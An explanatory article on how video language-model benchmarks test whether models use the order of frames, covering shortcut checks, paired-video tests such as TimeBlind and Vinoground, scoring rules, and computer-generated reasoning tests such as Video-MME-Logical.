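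Sheikholeslami and colleagues recommend using a panel of models that won't later take the test. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025), which sorts questions by whether they need language, static content or order, likewise warns that its reliance on GPT-4o and Gemini may bias the sorting. A stronger panel would find more shortcuts, but it could also answer questions that smaller models can't, and so reveal that those questions depend on time. Either way, the label depends on which models were used, so a designer should repeat the check when better models come out.

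Filtering can also remove too much. When Song and colleagues screened questions for a new benchmark, they dropped those that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from text or one frame. They also dropped those that the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B could answer from 32 frames, either shuffled or in order. Dropping questions answered from in-order frames removes easy questions whether or not they need time, so the remaining questions are hard but not necessarily temporal.

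### Where does a model get the order from?

Even when a question depends on order, a model can take the order either from the sequence of pictures or from the frames' position markers. These normally agree, so in *Causality Matters*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) reversed one at a time. Reversing only the markers lowered the probability Qwen2.5-VL-7B assigned to the right answer by less than two percentage points, while reversing only the frames lowered it by up to 15. The researchers concluded that order comes mainly from causal attention, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so later frames build on earlier ones.

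But a drop in the probability of the original answer could mean that the model followed the reversed pictures, or just that the conflict confused it. Rahman separated these possibilities by scoring each reply against two answers, one that fits the original clip and one that fits the reversed clip. This works for questions whose answer changes when the clip is reversed, such as whether a ball rolls left or right.

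He compared two open models, Qwen3-VL and Molmo2. Their 8B versions score nearly the same on TempCompass, a benchmark of short clips, and both gain about the same amount from seeing the full video instead of one frame. The lower three rows of the table cover 232 TVBench questions about which way an object moves, on which guessing would score 25%.

| | Qwen3-VL 8B | Molmo2 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on TempCompass | 74.3% | 73.7% |
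| Gain from full video over one frame on TempCompass | 23 points | 20 points |
| Frames reversed, markers agree with them: reports the reversed motion | 79% | 60% |
| Frames reversed, markers run forward: reports the reversed motion | 65% | 8% |
| Frames reversed, markers run forward: reports the original motion | 5% | 67% |

Molmo2 can read a backwards video well when the markers match the frames. If the frames stay reversed but the markers are put in forward order, it reports motion in the original direction. Qwen3-VL mostly follows the frames. With forward frames and reversed markers, Molmo2's accuracy on TempCompass questions about things that change fell from 97% to 37%, while Qwen3-VL's fell from 97% to 90%.

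Molmo2 is a problem for Shi and colleagues' explanation. Its image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so the order in which they arrive matters much less. Causal attention may explain how some models work out the order, but it can't explain how all of them do.

I would not call Molmo2's method a shortcut, though.

The markers are correct in ordinary use, and the model still needs the frames to determine what happened at each point. The test does show that two models with the same score can fail on different inputs. If software misnumbered the frames, Molmo2 would tend to make errors that Qwen3-VL would not.

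This evidence comes only from models under 10 billion parameters, and the test needs access to a model's internals, so it can't be run on closed models like Gemini. The conflict is also artificial, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would fail on normal video. The Qwen3-VL result is less certain on TempCompass. On the TempCompass questions that the model could not answer from one frame, the 8B version leaned towards the pictures, but the 4B version showed no clear preference.

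### The bias towards events running forward

Reversed clips are harder for nearly all of these models, even with no conflict. TempCompass includes 95 reversed clips, such as a construction time-lapse that looks like a demolition when played backwards. Rahman found that models tend to describe that clip as a building going up. In six of the seven models he tested, 59% to 75% of the errors on reversed clips matched the correct answer for the forward version, compared with about 37% if the errors had been random.

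This bias can't explain the difference between Qwen3-VL and Molmo2, since both have it to a similar degree, but it complicates any test that plays videos backwards. A model may follow order well and still answer wrongly when a building is coming down. Reversal can also make a question easier. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 38% on the original moving-object clips and 79% on the reversed ones. The objects often slide into view and slow down, so reversing a clip moves the action to the end, and this model seems to rely mostly on the late frames.

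### A checking procedure

The first check below establishes that the question works at all. The rest are ordered by how much information they give the model, starting with the least. Designers should run each check several times with the options rearranged, on more than one model.

1. Give people and a strong model the full video. If people can't agree on the answer, the question needs rewriting. If people can answer it but the model can't, the later checks will reveal little with that model, because it would probably fail them anyway.

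2. Remove the video, and then the question as well, leaving only the options. A model that is still reliably right has found a shortcut in the text, and the usual remedy is better wrong options. If it fails, the designer knows only that this model found no shortcut.

3. Show one frame, and repeat with frames from different parts of the clip. The first frame alone is a poor choice, because it can give away which event came first. Success means that the question needs a picture but not time. Captions of the frames are worth trying too: Song and colleagues found that they came within five points of full-video accuracy on 23 of 78 benchmarks, compared with eight for a single frame. But success with captions in order shows only that the model didn't need the images.

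4. Compare the most and least relevant frames, as TempCore does. A large difference means that the answer depends on seeing particular moments. No difference means little if the clip is short or if the models were wrong both times.

5. Shuffle the frames, and make sure that nothing else gives the order away. When Rahman let the written timestamps move with the shuffled frames, Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy on questions about change rose from 43% to 67%. When each frame kept its original position marker, Molmo2 8B scored almost as well on TempCompass as it did with the video in order (72% against 74%). If a model succeeds without these clues, the question doesn't need order, though it may still need several frames, as questions about speed often do. If it fails with shuffled frames but succeeds with ordered ones, that is good evidence that order matters, at least for that model. *TimeBlind* (2026)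 reports this kind of failure for GPT-5, whose accuracy was near chance with shuffled frames, with one frame and with text alone.

6. Play the clip backwards, if the answer should then change. A model that gives the right answer in both directions is following the order of events. One that gives the original answer both times may be ignoring order, or may just expect events to run forward, so it is best to use motion that looks natural either way, such as an object moving left or right. With an open model, the designer can then set the position markers against the frames to find out which of them the model follows.

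## Do paired videos force a model to use time?

The checks in the previous section remove information from a question to test whether a model can still answer it. A minimal pair builds the same check into the benchmark by using two videos that have the same still content and differ only in one temporal property, such as which way a door moves. The model sees one video at a time, and the right answer to each question changes between the two.

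*TimeBlind*, the strictest of the tests below, asks two questions about both videos, which makes four trials. If one clip shows someone opening a door and the other shows the same person closing it, the right answers are:

| | Is the person opening the door? | Is the person closing the door? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening clip | Yes | No |
| Closing clip | No | Yes |

A model that ignores the video receives the same input for both clips. If it always answers "yes", it gets two of the four trials right, and it also gets two if it always assumes that the door is opening. Guessing occasionally gets all four. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a question with probability p, whichever clip it has. It is then right about both clips with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. For two questions answered independently, the chance of four right answers is at most

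1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, or 6.25%.

So random guessing scores 1/16 on average, which is also the highest average score possible for a model that can't tell the two clips apart. A strong prior lowers such a model's score here, though it raises the score on an ordinary test.

This argument applies only to information that the two clips share. The question is worded identically for both, so a model can't get both right from the text alone. Visual shortcuts are ruled out only to the extent that the clips match. A frame from the middle of the door's swing fits both clips, but the last frame shows an open door in one and a shut door in the other. A model that knew it was looking at the last frame could get all four trials right by assuming that the door had moved.

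### From reversed clips to matched recordings

In *TempCompass*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) made pairs of videos by editing stock footage. They reversed clips so that a movement or change ran the other way. To test speed, they put a clip and a faster or slower copy of it in one video, one above the other, and then swapped their positions. To test the order of events, they joined two clips end to end in both orders. The benchmark has 410 videos and 7,540 test items in four formats, from yes/no questions to caption writing.

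A model that answers "melting" for any video of ice cream will be right about a clip of ice cream melting and wrong about the same clip played in reverse. But TempCompass averages accuracy over individual questions, so the model still gets credit for half of the pair.

The three kinds of edit cover four of the benchmark's five topics, but not naming an action, where shortcuts work best. SPHINX-v2, a model for still images, scored 89.9% on the multiple-choice action questions in 2024, and between 36% and 45% on the other four topics. Rahman found that newer models could answer about half of the action questions from blank frames, against a chance level of 29%. Putting the frames in order added one point on actions but 37 on questions about how something changes.

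*Vinoground* (Zhang, Cai and Lee, 2024) uses natural footage instead of edited clips, because a reversed clip may show something impossible and two unrelated clips joined together change abruptly in the middle. GPT-4 wrote pairs of captions with the same words in a different order, such as a man eating before he watches TV and a man watching TV before he eats. The researchers then looked for a real clip to fit each caption and collected 500 pairs, mostly of clips under ten seconds.

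They also scored the pairs more strictly, following an earlier test with photographs. A pair counts toward the text score only if the model picks the right caption for both videos, toward the video score only if it picks the right video for both captions, and toward the group score only if all four choices are right. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, scored 54.0% on text, 38.2% on video and 24.6% on group. Its group score rose to 35.0% when it reasoned step by step. People had a group score of 90.0%, with each answer decided by a majority vote of ten people. Their group score fell to 85.2% when they saw 32 sampled frames instead of the full video.

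Without any frames, GPT-4o's text score was 10.0%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it tended to pick the more likely caption both times.

Zhang and colleagues give the chance level for the group score as 16.67%, which is too high for most of their models. That figure is for a model that rates how well each caption fits each video, where random ratings put both correct pairings above both wrong ones one time in six. Most of their models instead answered four separate two-way questions, and guessing gets all four right one time in 16, or 6.25%. Qwen2-VL-7B's 15.2%, which they counted as no better than chance, was therefore more than twice the chance level.

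Natural footage also matches less closely, since the man who eats first in one clip may be a different man in a different room from the one in the other clip. For *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* (2026), three annotators checked all 500 pairs and removed those with different people, objects or scenes, which left 60 of the 83 pairs about changes of camera viewpoint. The more two clips differ, the more chances there are that a detail in a single frame hints at the answer, although a different room doesn't by itself reveal whether the man ate first.

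Krojer, Komeili and colleagues introduced a larger benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs, in *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*. Its roughly 55,000 items come from nine sources, including first-person video, robot recordings and intuitive-physics tests from cognitive science. According to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, software matched the videos automatically. Both videos in a pair come with the same question, and the model must answer correctly for both, so the chance level is 25%. People scored 92.9%, and the best open model in 2025 scored 40.2%.

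### What TimeBlind contains

TimeBlind has 600 instances, each with two videos and two questions, which gives 2,400 video-question pairs. Half of the questions are yes/no and half offer two options. GPT-5 drafted the questions and a description of each video. Ten people then recorded 57.7% of the videos, keeping the same props, people and camera angle within a pair. Another 24.0% came from the internet, with both videos in a pair taken from the same source video where possible, and 18.3% came from simulation software such as the Unity game engine. Two reviewers checked every instance, and only those that both approved in full were kept.

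GPT-5 was used for drafting and was also tested, so the developers checked whether this had given it an advantage. On 50 extra instances written by people, GPT-5 scored 48.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 52.0%, close to their results on the main set (46.3% and 48.2%). Fifty instances are too few to rule out a small advantage, but a large one looks unlikely.

The questions fall into three levels of about equal size. "Events" are about what happened, such as whether the man opened or closed the door, or whether the apple turned from red to yellow or the reverse. "Event attributes" are about how it happened (speed, force, magnitude, duration, direction and number of repetitions). "Structural event logic" is about how events relate, such as which of two presses turned off a light, or whether someone held a cup longer than a book.

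More than half of the logic questions are about timing, and they use 13 relations between time intervals that the computer scientist James Allen set out in 1983. Suppose someone lifts a cup and a book. Lifting the cup comes *before* lifting the book if there is a gap between them, and *meets* it if the cup stops exactly as the book starts to rise. It *overlaps* lifting the book if the book starts to rise while the cup is still moving and keeps rising after the cup stops. Earlier tests mostly covered only which event came first. The finer distinctions depend heavily on frame sampling, because at 1 FPS a half-second gap can fall between two frames. The published percentages are consistent with 108 timing instances, or about eight per relation, which is too few to show which relations are hard for a model.

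### Scoring four answers together

TimeBlind reports four measures. Ordinary accuracy is the share of all 2,400 trials that the model gets right. Video accuracy requires the model to answer both questions about a video correctly, and question accuracy requires it to answer the same question correctly for both videos. Instance accuracy, the main measure, requires correct answers in all four trials.

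The table gives results at 1 FPS. The fourth column shows ordinary accuracy raised to the fourth power, which is what instance accuracy would be if errors were independent.

| | Accuracy | Video accuracy | Question accuracy | Instance accuracy if errors were independent | Instance accuracy observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 57.8% | 34.8% | 18.1% | 11.2% | 9.6% |
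| Qwen3-VL 235B | 66.9% | 51.7% | 38.1% | 20.0% | 25.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 68.7% | 52.4% | 41.0% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 67.2% | 58.5% | 35.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 66.0% | 60.2% | 33.7% | 48.2% |
| People | 99.3% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.2% | 98.2% |

If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would get all four trials right on about 36% of instances (0.773⁴), ten points below the observed score. The observed score is higher because the errors cluster, with several in some instances and none in others. For example, if a model makes nine errors across ten instances (40 trials), only one instance is fully right when each error falls in a different instance, but seven are when all the errors fall in three instances.

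The model averaged about 1.7 errors per failed instance, while a random guesser would average 2.1, so some of its failures were probably slips on pairs it partly understood.

The gap between ordinary and instance accuracy doesn't by itself show that high accuracy often comes from shortcuts, though the developers take it as a sign of this. A model that used no shortcuts and got 90% of trials right, with independent errors, would have an instance accuracy of only 66%. The scoring rule also affects comparisons between benchmarks. *VideoChat3* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 82.8% on TempCompass. The model's instance accuracy on TimeBlind is 48.2%, but most of the apparent drop comes from the scoring rule, since its ordinary accuracy on TimeBlind is 76.2%.

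Comparing question accuracy with video accuracy is a better way to look for shortcuts. A model that answers as if the door is opening in both clips gets both questions right for one clip and both wrong for the other, so its video accuracy is 50% and its question accuracy is zero. LLaVA-Video 7B shows this pattern clearly, with question accuracy below random guessing. The gap between the two measures is nearly 17 points for LLaVA-Video, about nine for GPT-5 and six for Gemini 3 Pro, so the strongest models also sometimes answer as if both clips show the same event, but less often.

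Models that generate video make this mistake too. *The Flip Test* (2026) tested 11 of them on pairs of starting frames that should lead to opposite outcomes, such as two versions of a seesaw, and only two beat chance. Among the pairs that judges could read clearly, the models produced the same outcome for both frames in 72% of real pairs and 89% of simulated ones.

### How far do the controls hold?

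GPT-5's instance accuracy was 4.5% with one random frame, 3.0% with shuffled frames and 1.5% with no video. All three are below the 6.25% limit for a model that cannot tell the clips apart. Without the video, its question accuracy was 9.4%, about what we would expect if it gave its preferred answer to each question nine times in ten. These controls do not rule out the shortcut of using the final frame, because a randomly chosen frame usually comes from elsewhere in the clip.

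The developers also used an image model to measure how similar the paired videos' frames were. GPT-5 scored 45.6% on the most similar 30% of pairs and 47.8% on the least similar 30%, so the remaining differences in appearance don't seem to help it much.

*ORDO* (2026) repeats the shuffling test with two open models, which scored 6.7% and 4.2%. After extra training on examples that depend on frame order, they scored 10.5% and 7.0%. The 10.5% suggests that the first model had found differences that remain after shuffling. Some of TimeBlind's questions may allow this, since a broad wave and a slight one can differ in how far the hand reaches, regardless of frame order.

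The same source found that the 600 instances use only 280 distinct pairs of videos, though *Plan-and-Verify* counts 300, so many instances share their footage. TimeBlind gives a 95% confidence interval of 44.2% to 52.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, which treats the instances as independent. If instances with the same footage always succeeded or failed together, the interval would be about 42% to 54%. The wider interval hardly matters next to a 50-point gap with people, but it makes small differences between models even less certain. The two-point difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro was already not statistically significant.

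### Frame rate, size and longer reasoning

Some of the failures at 1 FPS come from missing frames. All four models in the table had their highest instance accuracy at 5 FPS and scored lower at 10 FPS.

| Frame rate | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Molmo2 8B | Qwen3-VL 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 FPS | 48.2% | 46.3% | 31.2% | 25.8% |
| 5 FPS | 56.2% | 51.0% | 31.7% | 35.0% |
| 10 FPS | 49.7% | 49.3% | 29.2% | 26.5% |

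GPT-5's score changes are hard to interpret. In another experiment, it scored 49.2% with eight frames per video, about as many as 1 FPS gives for clips of this length. That score differs from its 1 FPS result by three points, while the gain from 1 to 5 FPS is less than five. The gains of eight and nine points for Gemini and Qwen are more convincing.

Making a model bigger helped less than letting it reason for longer. Qwen3-VL's score rose from 19.7% with 8 billion parameters to 25.8% with 235 billion. The model also has "thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. On a random 30% of the benchmark, the 8B thinking version scored 27.8%, slightly above the standard 235B model's 25.6%, and the 235B thinking version scored 36.1%. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 46.7% to 50.0%, which is only six more instances out of 180.

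The results also vary by level:

| Instance accuracy | Events | Event attributes | Structural event logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 45.1% | 12.7% | 19.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 55.4% | 18.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 | 58.3% | 32.4% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.5% | 37.3% | 58.3% |

Molmo2, a small open model, beat Gemini 3 Pro on events but fell far behind on logic. Within the attribute scores, results varied widely by category. Gemini got 57.1% on speed and 24.3% on direction, while GPT-5 got 21.4% and 40.0%. But a single category can contain very few cases. The percentages for force are consistent with a total of 18 instances, so Gemini's 50.0% and GPT-5's 16.7% would be nine instances and three.

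TimeBlind's published results include no model from the generations after GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which both came out in 2025. The best score on TVBench has since reached 87%, so TimeBlind's 48.2% is best read as a figure for late 2025. The best models of December 2026 have very likely passed it, but by how much is unknown.

### Can a model train for the test?

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, used paired videos for training. They reversed or mirrored training clips and rewarded the model for changing its answer if the question depended on the motion, and for keeping it if the question was about something like colour. They also built DyBench, a paired test with 3,014 videos.

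The method rewards any different answer to the altered clip, because nobody has labelled the right one. A model could in principle learn to detect footage that looks reversed and switch its answer without following the event. To discourage this, the method also requires correct answers to the original clips and includes questions about static content, where always switching is penalized. Du and colleagues found that the gains carried over to clips with rearranged segments, which were not in the training data. This is fairly good evidence that the model learned something about order beyond the two edits.

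The training in *ORDO* raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on Vinoground's caption choices from 76.2% to 83.9%. These figures count single choices, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's text score of 54.0%, which counts pairs. But a model that gets 76.2% of choices right must get between 52% and 76% of pairs right, depending on how its errors are spread across the pairs. So before the training, this 9B open model was already roughly level with GPT-4o, the best model of 2024, or ahead of it. The training then added about 14 to 16 points to its score on pairs.

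Low scores on paired tests partly reflect what models were trained on. Training on one kind of pair also makes similar pairs easier, so it is worth testing whether any improvement carries over to pairs made in a different way.

### What a pair leaves untested

TimeBlind's clips average 8.5 seconds, so a model can usually fit a whole clip into its input at several frames per second. The test therefore provides little evidence of whether a model can find an event in an hour of footage or remember it until it is needed. The model can also learn what to look for from the two answer choices. When asked whether a girl gradually speeds up or slows down, it has to compare two descriptions with the clip, which is easier than noticing the change of speed unprompted and describing it.

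In categories such as force and magnitude, the model has to judge degree from a single clip. For example, it must decide whether someone closes a door "gently" without seeing the forceful version. The developers acknowledge that such boundaries can be subjective, but their reviewers agreed on 93.4% of the judgements about event attributes. People also answered under the same restriction as the models. Each person saw one video with one question, and different people took the four trials of an instance. They scored 98.2%, partly because the reviewing had removed instances that people disagreed about, but the score does show that the remaining questions are clear to people who see only one side of the pair.

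The most important limit of paired videos is that they test whether a model can tell two courses of events apart, which often takes very little inference. A model can tell opening from closing using two well-chosen frames in a known order. Even TimeBlind's questions about causes usually involve a couple of events, so the model doesn't have to carry forward a long series of results.

The paired format allows harder pairs. In the cups example, the order of the two swaps decides which cup hides the ball. Two clips, one for each order, would make a minimal pair that a model could solve reliably only by tracking the ball through both swaps. A designer could add as many swaps as they liked, but a wrong answer would still not show at which swap the model lost track of the ball.

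## What do computer-generated videos reveal about the steps of reasoning?

Evaluators need a record of where the ball was after every swap to find the swap at which a model lost track of it. Someone would have to write that record by hand for a filmed game, but procedural generation produces it with almost no extra work. A program chooses the objects and their movements, draws the video from those choices and fills in a question template. Its record of those choices therefore gives the right answer and every intermediate state exactly.

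Kwan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Video-MME-Logical*, built a broad test this way and released it in June 2026.

### From the record of swaps to the mark

For a cup task, their program writes down where the ball starts, which two cups change places at what time, and where the ball ends up. An easy item might have this record, with the four positions labelled A to D from left to right:

| Time | Cups that change places | Ball afterwards |
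|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | None (the ball goes under A) | A |
| 2–4 s | A and D | D |
| 4–6 s | B and D | B |
| 6–8 s | A and C | B |
| 8–10 s | B and C | C |

The program turns the record into a video, at 30 frames per second, of cups sliding around a table. The model has to identify which cup hides the ball at the end and answer with a letter inside a pair of answer tags. A script then compares the letter with the record. In this example, the correct answer is C.

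In a companion task, the model lists the swaps in a set format, and the script gives credit only if the whole list matches. Suppose a model misses the third swap. The ball wasn't under A or C at the time, so the model would still answer C and pass the first task, but its incomplete list would fail the second.

Random guessing would identify the final cup one time in four, but it would get all four swaps right only about once in 1,300 attempts, because each swap could involve any of six pairs of cups. A correct list of swaps is therefore much better evidence that a model followed the video. But listing the swaps also requires more than the original question does, since a viewer can answer that question by tracking one cup and ignoring every swap that doesn't involve it.

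### Results by operation and difficulty

Video-MME-Logical has 25 task types in five groups, which Kwan and colleagues call operations. State tracking (eight tasks) means following something hidden, such as a ball or a face-down card. Sequential counting (five) means keeping a running total, such as how often a symbol appears. Temporal ordering (four) includes reading a word from letters that light up one at a time. Dynamic spatiality (four) covers paths, rotations and speeds. Structural composition (four) means assembling a whole from partial views, for example to count small objects while a large one passes in front of them.

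Each task has 50 videos at each of three difficulty levels, which makes 3,750 test videos. The program sets the difficulty by varying the length of the video and the complexity of its events. In the cup tasks, easy videos last 10 seconds and have 4 swaps, and hard ones last 20 seconds and have 8.

People scored 95.9% overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 28.6%, GPT-5.4 22.7%, and the best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 12.5%.

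| Operation | People, easy | People, hard | Gemini 3.1 Pro, easy | Gemini 3.1 Pro, hard | GPT-5.4, easy | GPT-5.4, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 99.2% | 93.5% | 14.0% | 3.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Sequential counting | 97.6% | 93.2% | 58.4% | 30.8% | 56.4% | 5.6% |
| Temporal ordering | 99.0% | 93.5% | 38.5% | 32.5% | 38.0% | 32.0% |
| Dynamic spatiality | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% | 29.0% | 24.0% |
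| Structural composition | 97.0% | 93.5% | 32.0% | 16.5% | 26.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini score almost the same on counting in the easy videos, but on the hard videos GPT-5.4 loses nine tenths of its score and Gemini loses about half. Scores on ordering hardly fall. With the five operations weighted equally, Gemini's average score falls by about a third from easy to hard and GPT-5.4's by about half. A single overall score would not show how much each model's performance falls with difficulty, or on which operations.

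Qwen3-VL's "thinking" versions beat its standard ones on TimeBlind's paired videos, but thinking versions had mixed results on these computer-generated videos. KimiVL's thinking version scored 7.6%, up from 2.9% for the standard one, but Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 11.9% to 6.6% and Qwen3-VL-30B's from 11.8% to 10.3%. Kwan and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps only if it is based on what happened in the video.

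### What happens when the steps are marked

Eight of the 25 tasks ask for intermediate states. On these tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 17.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.8%, the best open model 3.6% and people 96.1%. GPT-5.4 reproduced 63% of the easy counting sequences but only 2.5% of the easy state-tracking ones, and none of the medium or hard ones. In one published cup example, it named the right final cup but gave the wrong swaps.

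Kwan and colleagues point out that Gemini beats GPT-5.4 overall on the easy counting and ordering tasks, while GPT-5.4 is well ahead on tasks that require the steps. They take this as a sign that a better final score doesn't guarantee a better account of the process. That is plausible, but the two sets of scores cover different tasks. Counting the cubes in a structure, for example, has no step-by-step version. A cleaner comparison would test each model on both the answer and the steps for the same videos.

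When a model lists the wrong swaps, it may have misread the video or lost its place while combining what it read. *VideoReasonBench* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) separates these two errors. Each of its 240 videos shows 5 to 14 operations on a hidden state, such as slides in a number puzzle whose tiles are covered, and the state is visible only at the start or the end. The 1,440 questions ask the model to recall the operations, work out the hidden state, or predict how further operations would change it.

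When the researchers replaced the video with a written summary of its key information, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 27.4% to 72.2%, and that of Seed1.5-VL, a model from ByteDance, rose from 11.5% to 69.4%. So most of their errors came from misreading the video. Reasoning also mattered, since turning on Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking mode raised its score with video from 18.8% to 27.4%. The same increase in thinking added less than 2.5 points on four older video benchmarks.

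Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models on VideoReasonBench, at 56.0%. People scored 73.8% and took almost four minutes per question. Gemini got 69.2% when asked to recall the order of operations and 63.3% when asked for the resulting state, so it seems to have lost little accuracy in combining the operations. But it had help recognizing the cup swaps. Liu and Lee point out that the benchmark marks them with arrows drawn on the frames, so a model can read a swap from a still image.

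Swaps are much harder for models to detect without arrows. Liu and Lee tested models on 100 generated videos with three identical cups or cards and five swaps, and all the models they hadn't trained for the task scored close to one in three, the chance level. Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning was often logical but included swaps that hadn't happened. Gemini models sometimes reported swaps even in videos with none, although they could identify where the ball started.

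### Marking rules and missing frames

The scoring script probably lowers some scores by rejecting answers in the wrong format. Nine of the 25 tasks in Video-MME-Logical are multiple choice. If each has four options, as the published examples do, random guessing in the right format would score about 9% overall. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 0.0%. Most of its answers must have been in a form the script couldn't accept, because weak reasoning doesn't explain a score that far below guessing.

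Stronger models also answer in the wrong format. On a published question about how many times a ball changes direction in a maze, both GPT-5.4 and the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B answer with a letter. The state-tracking scores of 3.0% and 3.8% in the table are also below the roughly 9% expected from guessing, so they can't be measuring tracking alone. Wrong formats could be one reason for the low scores, and another could be a consistent mistake, such as always naming the starting cup when the ball usually ends up elsewhere.

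Exact matching also gives no credit for answers that are nearly right, such as a count of 8 instead of 9 or a list with one wrong swap. As with TimeBlind's instance accuracy, a model can get most parts right and still score low. Kwan and colleagues acknowledge that their script may reject a valid account written in a different form. VideoReasonBench avoids part of this problem by using a language model to judge the answers, and its average scores moved by less than one point when the researchers changed the judge.

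Frame sampling is the other possible cause of failure. The models received 2 frames per second, or one frame in every 15. In the published cup example, each swap lasts about two seconds, so the model gets about four frames of it. When two neighbouring cups swap, each moves about a quarter of the distance between cups from one sampled frame to the next, well within Liu and Lee's limit of half that distance. Two outer cups in a row of four would move about three quarters of it, which exceeds the limit, though the other two cups stay put and make the swap easier to work out. So 2 FPS may make some swaps hard to follow, but it can't explain why state tracking is close to zero.

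Frame sampling affects other tasks more. In one published example, which involves counting partly covered objects, some arrangements are visible for less than a fifth of a second and can fall between two sampled frames. The human score doesn't show how much this matters, because it is unclear whether people saw all 30 frames per second. Kwan and colleagues say that people had the same visual input as the models, but also that they were shown the video.

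GPT-5.4's counting score drops from 56.4% on easy videos to 5.6% on hard ones, even though the answer format and sampling rate are the same. Grading and sampling therefore don't explain the drop very well. Something in the hard videos themselves must add difficulty, although longer answers are also more likely to fail an exact match.

### Training on half a million examples

A generator can also produce training data. Kwan and colleagues generated 500,000 examples and trained Qwen3-VL-8B on samples of five sizes. They trained one series of models on the answers alone and another on the answers plus written reasoning, which GPT-5.4 composed when given the program's record.

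| Training examples | Answers only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 25,000 | 23.9% | 36.8% |
| 125,000 | 28.9% | 36.9% |
| 250,000 | 30.4% | 36.9% |
| 375,000 | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| 500,000 | 27.3% | 37.7% |

With written reasoning, the first 25,000 examples produced about nine tenths of the largest gain. The peak at 375,000 examples may be due to chance. Chance alone can move a score on 3,750 questions by about 1.6 points either way, and Kwan and colleagues report one run for each size. Their results show a plateau at just under 40%, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's score but less than half the human score.

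The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. As the training set grew from 25,000 to 375,000 examples, the score on hard spatial tasks rose from 53.0% to 69.5%, while the score on hard counting tasks fell from 20.4% to 3.2%. All the training videos were easy. The model may have learned strategies that suit short videos, and more examples of the same length would only reinforce them. Training on a mix of easy and hard videos would test this explanation.

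The researchers also froze the vision encoder and the connector, so only the language model could learn. If the frozen parts lose the detail that tells one cup from another, extra examples can't bring it back. The experiment therefore shows that one 8B model, trained in one way on easy videos, stopped improving. It doesn't show that generated data has a general ceiling, and Kwan and colleagues say themselves that larger models may behave differently. (The Decoder's *Video AI models hit a reasoning ceiling* describes a similar limit in models that generate video. On puzzles from another set of task generators, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 0.546 and people 0.974.)

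Liu and Lee got much further on their shell game with far less additional training. They took Molmo2, which already had extensive training in following objects, and trained it to write the object's coordinates every half second before answering. Training on 300 text-only examples took three minutes on one graphics processor and raised accuracy from about chance to 91%. A small Qwen model that they trained on 500 videos with only the final answers stayed at chance after 60 passes through the data. Their task is narrower, but the result suggests that a model's existing visual abilities, and whether it writes down the intermediate states, can matter more than the number of examples.

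### What newer models can do

The newest models Kwan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026, and later models seem to have no public scores on their test. The best available clue to how later models would do comes from another generated benchmark.

*SYNCR* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used three simulators to make 4,000 questions that each require two to four videos. One task is to put four clips of a collision scene in order, and another is to work out how far apart in time three cameras started filming the same event. GPT-5.4 averaged 37.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.0%, GPT-6 Astra 64.5% and people 89.5%. Guessing would score about 24%.

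GPT-6 Astra put every set of clips in the right order and scored 88% on the camera task, where GPT-5.4 had scored 36%. But when asked which object in two videos reached the highest speed, GPT-6 Astra scored 20%, below the chance level of 25%. People scored only 68% on that task.

These figures are imprecise. Ghazanfari and colleagues say they gave the closed models and the human testers 100 questions per task, but all 40 published scores are multiples of 4, which is what 25 questions per task would produce. With so few questions, a score on one task could easily be off by 15 points or more. But the 27.5-point jump in the average is too large to be luck. If GPT-6 Astra improved by a similar amount on Video-MME-Logical, the 28.6% is already out of date.

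### Do the results carry over to natural video?

Generated scenes have no motion blur, clutter or camera shake, and models have probably been trained on far more real footage than coloured shapes on a plain background. A model might therefore fail on generated scenes because they look unfamiliar, or succeed on them and then fail on messier footage.

Liu and Lee test the first possibility most directly. The Perception Test, a benchmark of filmed scenes, includes 189 clips of people playing the cups game, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on them. But many of the clips had cups that looked different, transparent cups, or no swaps. Liu and Lee removed these and kept only games with three cups, which left 65 clips. Gemini scored 31% on those and 34% on the videos they generated. Four other models scored between 34% and 42% on the filmed clips and between 30% and 34% on the generated ones.

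This is good evidence that the artificial look wasn't why the models failed. It is weaker evidence of how closely results on the two kinds of video agree, because guessing would typically score between 22% and 45% on 65 clips. When every model is near chance on both tests, we can't tell from the scores whether models that do better on one also do better on the other.

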